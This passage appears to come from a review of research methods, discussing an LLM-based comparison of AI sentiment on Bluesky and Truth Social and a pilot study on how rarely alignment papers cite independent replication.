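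The project also compared two social networks by having GPT-5 extract about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each. The write-up reported that 64 percent of claims on left-leaning Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15 percent on right-leaning Truth Social. A reader pointed out that the chart seemed to put Bluesky's 64 percent under "somewhat negative" and to show more very negative claims on Truth Social. One of the project's creators replied that the work was exploratory and low-effort, but that he still trusted the finding that Bluesky had hardly any praise for AI. GPT-5 also sometimes interpreted jokes as the opposite of what their authors meant.

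Because the two networks attract people with different politics, the comparison can't show what effect either format has. A more useful test would check whether researchers who write both essays and tweets state the same claim less exactly in the tweets. The project already had both essays and tweets, but it didn't match them by author and claim.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) reported a pilot study of whether alignment papers provide evidence that anyone else has checked them. None of the ten papers in the sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations substantively. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about attacking models or making them robust, where such tests are the main purpose.

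Finding zero out of ten leaves the true rate uncertain, and Navaie gives a 95 percent interval of 0 to 27.8 percent. With no successes in *n* papers, the upper end of this kind of interval is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96, so ten papers give 3.84 ÷ 13.84, or 27.8 percent. With 30 papers and no successes, it would fall to about 11 percent. Navaie argues that even 27.8 percent is low enough to show that independent checks aren't common. That is fair if the ten papers are typical and he classified them correctly, but no one else classified them. He is working on a larger study with at least 30 papers and a second person to check his judgements.

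The bigger problem is that he looked in the papers themselves, which can cite earlier audits but not replications done after publication. Lawrence Chan repeated part of Apple's experiment within days and published the result on LessWrong, but a count based on the original text of Apple's paper would have missed it. To find out how often people check alignment research, somebody would have to search later papers, blogs and forum comments for attempts to check each paper.
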